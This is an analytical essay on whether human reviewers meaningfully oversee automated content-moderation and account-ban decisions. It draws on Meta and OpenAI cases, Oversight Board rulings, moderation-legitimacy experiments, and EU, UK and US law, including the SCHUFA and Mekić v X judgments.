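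The auditor can find patterns that no single reviewer could. Suppose the platform banned 2,000 people for evasion in a month, 500 of them mainly because of a shared address. Second reviewers overturn 40% of the appeals against those 500 bans and 5% of the appeals against the rest. Each reviewer may have seen only one or two of the shared-address appeals, but the totals suggest that a shared address is poor evidence of evasion. People who appeal are probably more often innocent than people who don't, so the auditor should also check a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed.

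A platform can fairly object that a detailed notice shows real evaders what gave them away. Marta's notice also nearly reveals that somebody in her home was banned. One compromise is to tell users the type of evidence and show the exact signals only to the second reviewer and the auditor.

The workload is a weaker objection. If half of the 2,000 banned users appeal and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each appeal, the work takes about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. Reviewing every appeal carefully takes much less time than reviewing every flag carefully because there are far fewer appeals.

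### The nearest person takes the blame

If a newspaper wrote about Marta, the platform's simplest reply, that a reviewer had made a mistake, would be true but misleading. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system involved. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

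Elish's examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, but a control room light made it look closed because the light showed only the command sent to the valve. On the Air France flight, the autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving control to pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude. Much of the blame went to the operators. They did make mistakes, but other people had created the conditions that made those mistakes likely.

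Several people shaped Marta's ban before the reviewer saw it. The model's builders gave a lot of weight to a shared address, and could have tested how often this causes mistakes for people in shared homes and student halls. Someone else set the threshold, and a manager set the quota.

The earlier example of a million accounts shows how much the threshold alone can matter. The original threshold flagged 19,900 innocent accounts and the stricter one flagged 1,990. If reviewers clear 90% of the innocent accounts they see, the platform wrongly bans 1,990 people under the original threshold and 199 under the stricter one. To get down to 199 without changing the threshold, reviewers would have to clear 99%. The stricter threshold also misses more evaders, so there may have been a good reason not to choose it, and whoever made the choice should explain that reason.

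When many people contribute to a decision, each can blame another, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. A workable solution is for the company to be accountable to outsiders for the result and to name a person responsible for each internal decision. Reviewers would then be responsible for the cases they had time to judge, and their manager for how much time they had.

Companies can also blame software for a decision. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical faults after it suspended the No Kings account and faced complaints from Brazil's presidential campaign in October 2026. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a public statement on both matters on 20 October. Meta's explanation may be accurate, but blaming a fault leaves nobody to question. A fuller answer would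 cover who tested the system, who allowed it to suspend a prominent political account without review, and what has changed since.

### Appeals closed within minutes

On 24 September 2026 Jasmine Ault, who works in marketing in Toronto, found that Meta had disabled her Instagram account and her 20-year-old Facebook account. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News, recounts that Meta closed the case within minutes of her appeal and would not let her appeal again. Meta's only explanation was that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription that she believed included help from a person, but she got another chatbot, which closed her ticket.

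Ault suspects somebody tried to hack her account. Meta has not said publicly what rule she broke, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the ban was right. But she could not have defended herself even to a careful reviewer, because she did not know what she had supposedly done.

Constantin describes two similar cases from the New York Times's reporting. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, appealed when Meta accused her of fraud and deception. A week later Meta rejected her appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer regulator, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. Meta restored the accounts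 only after the newspaper intervened. In Australia, Meta banned a beautician, Madison Archer, in 2025 after she posted a video of herself with her daughter. It restored her business account and apologised after ABC News contacted it.

Journalists picked these cases because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how common wrongful bans are. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals, but some signers presumably did break the rules. The cases do show how the process can treat an innocent person. They also show that publicity worked after the appeal had failed, though most users can't get a newspaper to ask about their account.

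It is unclear how many of these appeals a person sees. In March Meta said that people would continue to play a key role in high-risk decisions such as appeals of disabled accounts, but Constantin reports that it also said it would give AI more power to handle appeals. A refusal within minutes suggests that a person either did not look at the appeal or looked very quickly. Neither would clearly contradict Meta's statement, since it did not promise that a person would review every appeal. Meta did not answer The Canadian Press's questions directly and pointed to a blog post about its support tools. It cited its figures on fewer mistakes to the New York Times, but these do not address complaints about appeals, since people who are still wrongly penalized need a way to get the decision reversed.

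Meta has a security reason for caution, because thieves also try to recover accounts. Constantin reports that in May hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. This risk justifies identity checks and perhaps delays, but not refusing to name the rule. The chatbot's failure doesn't support relying on chatbots.

### The Oversight Board's account cases

On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board published its first decision on an account ban (Oversight Board, *Public Comments Portal*, 2026). Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* upheld the ban but criticised how Meta had made the decision.

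Meta did not review the threats promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, and the company identified the threats only on its second internal review. Her position was the opposite of Rodney's, but the ordinary channel failed her too, and getting help depended on reaching somebody inside the company. The Board thought the delay was also unfair to the account holder, since earlier action would have given him more chances to change his behaviour.

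Meta's warnings were also poorly matched to the offences. It had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but only from broadcasting live, and the threats were ordinary posts. Instagram has no temporary suspension between that and a permanent ban. Even a careful user would struggle to learn the rules, because one Meta page gives five strikes as the threshold for a possible 30-day posting restriction and another gives ten.

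More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who said Meta had refused their appeals within moments or had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. The Board calls the reports of instant refusals anecdotal, but concludes from them that an appeal is not effective if it sends the decision back through the same automated process, which will probably repeat its mistake. The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons and platforms to prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially where a single violation leads to a ban.

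That is less than having a person review every appeal, and it leaves open who decides what an edge case is. If the platform uses the model's own confidence to decide, no person will review the model's confident mistakes. Marta's score of 0.93, for example, would not look like an edge case. A written explanation that contradicts the tool's evidence would be a better trigger for human review.

The Board also asks platforms to publish how many accounts they disable under each rule, broken down by region and language, and how many they disable after a government request. Its list does not include how many appeals succeed or how many are decided by a person, and outsiders need both figures to tell whether appeals work.

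Meta answered all of the Board's questions during the case. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered principles for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations, so Meta had no specific proposal to accept or refuse. The ban was already in force, so there was little left to carry out. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases.

The Oversight Board announced its next case on 2 December. According to the Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), in February Meta disabled an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation, and whose name included a racial slur. The account had posted nothing else. Two users reported it, and a human reviewer decided that the picture broke Meta's rule on dangerous organisations. If the same picture had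 appeared in an ordinary post, Meta would have removed the post. Meta argues that a profile picture helps show the purpose of the whole account.

Even though a person made this decision, it raises the question of whether one picture is enough for a permanent ban. The announcement mentions only the picture when it describes the reviewer's finding, but Meta also cites the slur in the account's name. A record made at the time would show whether the reviewer considered the name or Meta added that reason later.

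Meta referred both cases to the Board. The Board labels the December case a user appeal, but according to the announcement the user did not appeal. Under its current rules, the Board cannot accept appeals from users who have lost their accounts, though it has received "innumerable" complaints from them. Meta therefore chooses which of its bans the Board examines. The two accounts in these cases, one that threatened a journalist and one that displayed fascist leaders, are unlikely to resemble those wrongfully banned in the public comments. The Board would learn far more if it could draw 400 refused appeals at random. If it found that 10% were wrong, it would know the true rate to within about three percentage points.

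### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, at a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Eight months earlier OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account for violating its rules but failed to tell the police.

In a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that software detected the account and that people then reviewed it for rule violations and a possible referral to the police. They banned it in June 2025 but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral at the time. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities.

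Victims and witnesses who are suing OpenAI allege that its investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that department took part in the decision or that political or public relations concerns played any role. Kwon said the investigators report to him. It is unclear from his quoted remarks whether they had recommended a referral.

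Human reviewers examined the account, had the power to ban it and took long enough to argue about it, which is much more than Marta got. But OpenAI's published policy, quoted in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), allowed for a referral when reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method or a time. O’Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under the new criteria. So by OpenAI's own description, the old criteria were at least part of the failure. The plaintiffs say the reviewers were right and their superiors overruled them. In either version, blaming only the reviewers would make them a moral crumple zone.

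Choosing a better threshold is difficult. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of the account holders will go on to attack somebody. If reviewers cannot tell which ten, each account has a 0.1% probability, and under the threshold rule the company should tell the police about all of them only if a missed attack is more than 999 times as bad as a needless referral. Many people would say that a mass shooting is. But if the police could prevent only one attack in ten, an attack would have to be nearly 10,000 times as bad as a needless referral. The company would also report 9,990 people a year to the police over conversations that led to no attack. Reasonable people could set this threshold differently, and OpenAI set it alone. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for a national standard.

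Reviewers also could not assess an account that no tool had flagged. After the ban, the attacker opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for finding users who return after a ban, but discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. More careful review in June 2025 would not have prevented this error of omission.

Outsiders could not examine the decision until after the attack, and they have learned much of what they know about it from journalists and the courts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police. In September the province sued, and its attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered that the logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations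 about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI had argued for keeping the logs sealed, citing Canadian privacy law and the police investigation, among other reasons. The judge noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for this.

The logs will show what the reviewers could have read, as long as readers separate the conversations before the ban from those on the second account, but not what the reviewers did read, what they recommended or who made the final decision. The court would need the company's internal record for that, the same kind of record Marta's auditor would need.

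### Whether users accept human decisions more readily

Users see a decision as legitimate if they accept that the decider has the right to make it, even when they dislike the result. Experiments have had mixed results on whether people accept only human decisions. If they did, platforms would have a reason to keep human reviewers whatever their error rate.

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions, randomly attributing each to paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than either algorithms or juries, so expertise seems to have mattered more than simply being human. Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more to its perceived legitimacy than who had made it.

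In *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) had people use a simulated social network with moderated comments for two days. Participants who believed an AI had moderated the comments saw less accountability in the system, and trusted the decision less, than those who believed other users had. The difference was larger when the comment was ambiguous than when it was clearly harassment. However, participants did not consider the AI's moderation less fair.

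Decisions made jointly by an AI and a person have no clear advantage. In *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) told 676 participants that an AI, a person or both had classified posts for hate speech or suicidal thoughts. Participants trusted the AI as much as the person, though this depended on whether the label made them think of machines as accurate or as unable to understand people. Letting participants give feedback to the algorithm increased their trust.

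In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several designs for appealing against an algorithm's decision. None made people see the decision as fairer or more accountable than having no appeal did. People used their appeals to dispute the decision itself, but also to object to automation and to the platform's inconsistency.

These experiments predate the current language models, and attitudes may have changed as more people use them. In the first two, participants judged decisions about other people's posts, and someone who has just lost a nine-year-old business account may care more about speaking to a person. The results about ambiguous comments are the most useful for a platform, because those are also the cases where a human reviewer who knows the context is most likely to improve on the tool.

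However, trust is a poor measure of accountability. A platform could make Marta's ban more acceptable to onlookers by announcing that a person had reviewed it, even if the reviewer had no more than 14 seconds. An appeals process that reverses wrongful bans is worth having even if it doesn't improve the platform's reputation, so the number of wrongful bans it reverses is a better test than a survey of users.

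## What the law counts as a human decision

In the European Union, users who lose a post or an account have legal rights, whatever the platform has promised. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how platforms moderate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates what organisations do with personal data, and limits the decisions that software may make about people by itself. The DSA leaves data protection law intact, so platforms have to comply with both laws.

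### From the rules to the appeal

The Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) defines content moderation as activities "whether automated or not". No article requires a person to look at a post before a platform removes it, or at an account before the platform closes it. The Act requires human involvement later, when the user complains.

| Stage | Article | Platform's duty | Must a person take part? |
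|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing the rules | 14 | Act diligently, objectively and proportionately | No |
| Restricting a post or account | 17 | Give reasons and disclose any use of automation | No |
| Handling a complaint | 20 | Give a reasoned decision, free of charge | Yes |
| Settling a dispute outside the platform | 21 | Cooperate in good faith with an independent body | The body's members decide |
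| Suspending repeat offenders | 23 | Warn first, then assess each case | Not expressly |
| Reporting | 15 | Publish error rates of automated tools | No |

Article 14(4) also requires platforms to consider users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression. It doesn't define "proportionate", but the duty to be objective would help someone like Ben in the earlier example. The platform suspended him but only warned a more valuable user for the same insult, and it would struggle to present advertising income as an objective reason for treating them differently.

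Under Article 17, the platform must send its reasons by the day the restriction starts. It must state the restriction, the facts it relied on, the rule and why the content broke it, and how to challenge the decision. It must also disclose whether it used software to find the content or help make the decision. Meta told Jasmine Ault in Toronto only that her account "doesn't follow our rules", which would fall well short of this standard in the EU. Platforms don't have to give reasons to senders of deceptive bulk advertising, or to users whose contact details they lack.

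Article 17 is hard to apply to forecasts because it covers restrictions imposed on the ground that something the user posted is illegal or against the platform's terms. Suppose a platform hides a user's posts because a model predicts that moderators will ban that user within nine months. The platform cannot name a post that broke a rule, so it could argue that Article 17 doesn't apply and that it owes the user no notice under it. But Article 14(1) requires platforms to describe in their terms any restrictions they place on what users post, including their use of algorithmic decisions, so the platform could not lawfully keep the whole practice secret.

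Article 15 requires a yearly report with "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. It does not specify which indicators to use, and accuracy alone is a poor measure of a tool that looks for rare violations. The report must also state how many complaints the platform received and how many decisions it reversed. European law goes further here than the Oversight Board, which did not include reversals in the figures it said platforms should publish about account bans. However, a platform does not have to report how many complaints a person read.

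#### The complaint

Users have at least six months to complain. If a complaint shows that the user's conduct did not justify the measure, the platform must reverse it. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and forbids platforms from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

A platform would find it hard to argue that a few employees overseeing software that rejects thousands of complaints fulfill the duty to supervise. The law bans purely automated decisions, and software alone has decided any complaint that nobody opened. But the article sets no minimum time per complaint, so a reviewer who confirms the first decision in 14 seconds might satisfy its wording.

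Article 12 also requires platforms to let users contact them quickly through means that don't rely only on automated tools. A platform that offers only a chatbot breaks this rule, even if it handles formal complaints properly.

#### Outside bodies

Article 21 lets a user take the dispute to any certified out-of-court body, with or without complaining to the platform first. The body must be independent of both sides, and its members' pay must not depend on the outcome. It normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Users pay little or nothing, and a platform that loses must pay the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses.

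The body cannot force a platform to comply. In Bovens's terms, it is a forum that can question and judge but relies on others to impose consequences. A user can also go to court at any stage, and the European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Its €120 million fine against X, which Sekwenz and colleagues mention, was for matters such as the misleading blue checkmark, not wrongful bans.

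#### Repeat offenders

Article 23 applies to users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Before suspending one, the platform must consider the number of illegal posts, their share of everything the user posted, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. A system that only counts strikes would treat a user with five illegal posts among 5,000 the same as one with five among ten. Software can easily calculate the share but is less suited to judging intention.

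The same article lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. If careless reviewers wrongly reject a user's complaints, the platform could count those rejections against the user when deciding whether to process the next one.

#### Small platforms and volunteers

Every hosting service must give reasons under Article 17, but most small companies are exempt from Articles 15, 20, 21 and 23. A small forum must therefore explain a ban but need not offer an appeal.

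The position of volunteer moderators is less clear. The DSA defines moderation as something service providers do, and Article 17 refers to the provider's own terms. When a volunteer on Reddit removes a post for breaking one subreddit's own rule, Reddit could argue that the decision isn't its own. The counterargument is that Reddit supplies the removal button and requires users to follow community rules. If Reddit's argument succeeded, many decisions made by the people who know the context best would carry the fewest legal protections.

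### What the official figures show

Platforms filed 43% of the decisions in the EU's transparency database as fully automated, which is about 1.6 billion in 180 days, or nine million a day. The figure is unreliable because platforms mislabelled some decisions, as the filings of TikTok, X and Meta showed. It also doesn't measure how often a person became involved later, because each entry describes the original decision.

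According to the European Commission, out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. That rate doesn't show how often platforms are wrong overall, because people with strong cases are more likely to pursue them and the disputes are a tiny number compared with billions of decisions.

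The 52% also mixes different kinds of mistakes. People who reported a post can use these bodies too, so some reversals concern content that the platform wrongly left up. Some bodies rule for the user by default if the platform fails to send them the disputed content, which shows poor cooperation but not necessarily a bad decision. Users choose among the bodies and platforms pay most of the fees, so a body known for siding with users could attract more work. The rule on members' pay reduces this incentive but does not remove it.

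If independent reviewers checked a random sample of all restrictions and found 5% of them wrong, that would be consistent with the 52%, because the two figures describe different groups of decisions.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the credit score

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In each case the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, put their side and contest the decision.

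In the leading case, a bank refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and sends the score to banks. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that the banks made the actual decisions.

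In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court rejected that argument in three steps:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The calculation is automated profiling.
3. The score affects the person significantly, because banks draw strongly on it and a low score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases".

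The score itself was the automated decision, although a bank acted on it afterwards. The judges added that if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. They also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it applies even if the person doesn't object.

According to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023), the third step rests on a factual finding by the German court that referred the case. If banks had often lent to people with low scores, the result might have been different.

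### Mekić v X

Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, had more than 20,000 followers on X. On 11 October 2023 he shared a news story about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's software detected the Dutch word for child pornography and restricted his account. X stopped showing his name in search suggestions, removed his posts from search results, and hid them from the timelines of people who did not follow him.

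X did not tell him. He found out from other users and asked for an explanation on 13 October. Three days later X reviewed the restriction, concluded that it was a mistake and lifted it, again without telling him. He learned which post had caused it only in January 2024, from X's lawyers. By then he had brought two cases, which he argued himself.

#### The data protection case

The Amsterdam district court ruled on the data protection claim on 4 July (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). X argued that the decision was not automated because people had set the system's parameters. The court disagreed because the question was whether anyone took part in the decision to restrict this account. Human involvement requires a person who assesses the restriction, has the power to change it, and takes all the relevant data into account.

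The court also found that the restriction affected Mekić significantly. He used the account for his professional profile, and a suspected link to child abuse could have had serious consequences, such as a report to the American authorities. On this reasoning, losing a nine-year-old bookselling account would probably count as a significant effect, though losing one holiday photo probably would not.

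The court faulted X for failing to tell Mekić about the restriction at the time and for answering his request late and vaguely, but not for restricting the account while it investigated. It therefore did not analyse whether one of the three exceptions allowed the restriction, so the case is stronger authority on explanations than on when software may act alone. X had to disclose the factors behind the decision and the notes in Guano, its internal log of actions on accounts, but not its algorithm. It faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay.

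X released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out and appealed. The appeal court ordered extensive access on 14 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026). ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that the judges had read the full notes and checked X's claims of trade secrecy section by section. They rejected most of these claims because X could not show how disclosure to this user would do concrete harm.

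X could still hide its employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, since the times might help people who run bots. Hiding the names is compatible with accountability if the company answers for the decision. Hiding the times is a greater loss, because the gap between a flag and its confirmation is some of the best evidence of rubber-stamping. The ruling lets X withhold times only for automated actions, so a user could still ask for the times of human ones.

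#### The case under the Digital Services Act

On 5 July 2024, a day after the first ruling, a small-claims judge decided the other case (Court of Amsterdam, 2024). X argued that Article 17 covers only restrictions on specific posts, and that it had restricted the whole account. The judge held that hiding an account also hides its posts. The judge also held that X's size did not excuse its failure to explain its decision, because the DSA requires more of large platforms, and that an automatic reply and an email address were not a proper point of contact under Article 12.

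Mekić's victory was smaller than some accounts suggest. The judge found that X had broken Article 17 of the DSA but refused to formally declare a violation, because Mekić by then knew the reasons. The judge instead declared a breach of contract, since X had withheld part of a paid service, and awarded $1.87 in damages. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, writes that the court declared a violation of Articles 12 and 17. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, describes the damages as the first awarded under the DSA, though the order bases them on the contract.

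Leerssen reports that a Belgian court applied the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and awarded a much larger sum, €27,279.03, to Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, for hidden restrictions by Meta. Meta had not told Vandendriessche that the decision was automated or explained its logic and likely consequences, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*.

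Techdirt, an American technology blog, objects that Article 17 forces platforms to explain themselves to trolls and in effect bans them from hiding a malicious user's posts without telling that user. The objection has merit. When Twitch's software hides a suspected ban evader's messages, a notice would probably prompt the evader to open another account, and apart from the exception for bulk advertising, Article 17 leaves platforms little room to keep such measures secret. But Mekić was not a troll, and he discovered the restriction only because others could search for his name. Leerssen notes that a user would find it much harder to prove that a platform had shown their posts to fewer people. He considers widespread failure to give reasons a more urgent problem than excessive transparency, which seems right while platforms send notices as vague as the one Ault received.

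### A moderator who nearly always follows the tool

If a moderator confirms 98 of every 100 bans that a tool proposes, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the tool's score could itself be the decision, with the moderator in the position of the bank. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling to mean that, even if people took part in the lending decisions, they followed the scores in almost every case.

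A platform has one advantage over SCHUFA and the bank, which is that it runs both the tool and the review and can explain both. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and the judges worried that neither would have to explain the score. But that was a supporting reason for the ruling, and the main one was the score's decisive role, which can be just as strong inside one company. A court would still have to extend a ruling about loans to moderation.

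The rate of agreement alone cannot settle whether a decision counts as human. The judges put no number on "almost all cases", and a careful moderator with an accurate tool will agree with it most of the time. In the earlier example of three reviewers, the careful one agreed with the tool as often as the other two.

The important measure is how many decisions would have been different without the tool's recommendation. On English Wikipedia, editors and bots reverted most edits just above the red threshold, but they reverted nearly as many of the almost identical edits just below it, so the red flag changed few outcomes. They reverted fewer than half of the edits just above the orange threshold, but only a quarter without the flag, so the orange flag changed far more outcomes. Hiding the score from randomly chosen moderators would show how much it affects decisions on a given platform.

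The Amsterdam standard offers a simpler test for a single case. Marta, the bookseller in the earlier example, lost her account after a reviewer spent 14 seconds on it without opening either user's posts. The reviewer had the power to clear her but had not considered all the relevant data, so by that standard no human took part in the decision. A moderator who read both accounts' histories and reached the same conclusion as the tool would have made a human decision, even if the moderator agreed with the tool 98% of the time.

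If the ban counts as automated, it is unlawful unless an exception applies. The platform would probably argue that automation is necessary for its contract with users because it cannot run the service safely otherwise. That is plausible for deleting millions of spam accounts, but much less so for banning a nine-year-old account that a person could check in ten minutes. The platform might also argue that the DSA authorises the decision, but the Act only assumes that platforms use automation and leaves the GDPR's limits in place.

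Article 22 is even stricter about sensitive data such as political opinions, health and religion. Automated decisions may use such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest under a law. This is a problem for fitting penalties to a user's inferred personality and views, because a model trained on somebody's activity in r/The_Donald or r/ChapoTrapHouse could easily be using their politics. The GDPR's preamble adds that such automated decisions should not concern children, which matters to platforms like Roblox.

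### Britain and the proposed change in the EU

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. A platform may now let software alone make a significant decision on almost any lawful ground. Limits like the old ones still apply if the decision relies on sensitive data. The platform must tell the user about the decision and let them respond, contest it and have a person intervene. This brings the law closer to the DSA's approach, in which software may decide first and a person steps in if the user asks.

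The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is close to asking whether the moderator simply followed the score. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so the definition could become looser or tighter without a new Act.

In February 2024, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on content moderation that already treated a decision as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved. The regulator's wider guidance on AI warns against token involvement. Reviewers must weigh the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it. Marta's reviewer had the authority but would not meet the other requirements.

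In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. That would remove the best argument against automating Marta's ban, that a human could have checked the account in ten minutes. She would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the ban. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can amend the proposal, and it takes effect only if they both adopt it.

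### The United States

American users have no general federal right to an explanation, an appeal or a human decision when a platform removes a post or closes an account. Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove. The First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits what legislators can require of platforms. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to show in a feed as protected expression.

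A Texas law requires large platforms to tell users why they removed a post and to let them appeal. The Supreme Court sent the challenges to this law and a similar Florida law back to the lower courts without settling whether states may require such explanations. An American in Mekić's position would therefore depend mainly on the promises in X's terms of service, which let the company withdraw features "at any time and for any reason". The Amsterdam judge struck that clause down under European consumer law.
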